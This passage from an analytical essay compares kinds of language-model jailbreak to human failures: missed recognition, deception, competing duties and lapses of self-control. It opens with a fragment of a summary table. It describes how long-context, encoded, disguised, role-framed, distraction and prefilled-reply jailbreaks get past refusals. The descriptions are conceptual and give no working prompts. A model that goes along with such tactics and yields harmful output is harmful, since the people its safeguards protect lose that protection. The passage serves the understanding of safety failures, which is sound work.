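| Distraction | Unclear | No clean test | Unclear, and very long reasoning can go with failure | Doing a second task |
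| Agent with a deadline (no jailbreak) | Almost always | More messages bring more violations, but also more turns | Mixed | Putting another duty first |

Jailbreaks that use long inputs best fit the explanation that the model did not recognise the request. They resemble the case of the runners who missed a fight beside the path while counting, but the runners had a second task, whereas the model only has more text to search. A harmful passage is harder to find in a longer document, much as a face is harder to find in a larger crowd.

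Jailbreaks that use unusual encodings or blurry images also fit this description fairly well, even though the model can often read the words. Many of the hurried students likewise saw the man in the doorway and realised only later, when asked, that he might have needed help. The cause is probably different for the model, since its safety training may have included few requests in these forms.

Jailbreaks that disguise a request are harder to classify. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar posing as the homeowner has been deceived but has not lapsed morally. If a reworded request hides its purpose equally well, a model that answers it makes a similar mistake. Other disguises leave the harm obvious but supply a role or a reason for going along with it. A model that complies with one of these is more like a person who puts another duty ahead of avoiding harm.

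Distraction most closely resembles a laboratory memory task, but it has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's automated attacker sometimes succeeded by getting a model to spend its reasoning on unrelated work. The model could then reason for unusually long, so it had the opportunity to consider safety but may never have returned to the question.

The description "self-control failed" would fit a model that recognised the harm, began to refuse and then could not keep refusing as the load increased. The closest example is a jailbreak that supplies the start of a harmful reply, because the model's internal signs of harm can remain while it continues the reply. But that jailbreak works by making it look as if the model has already started to comply, and it does not depend on load.
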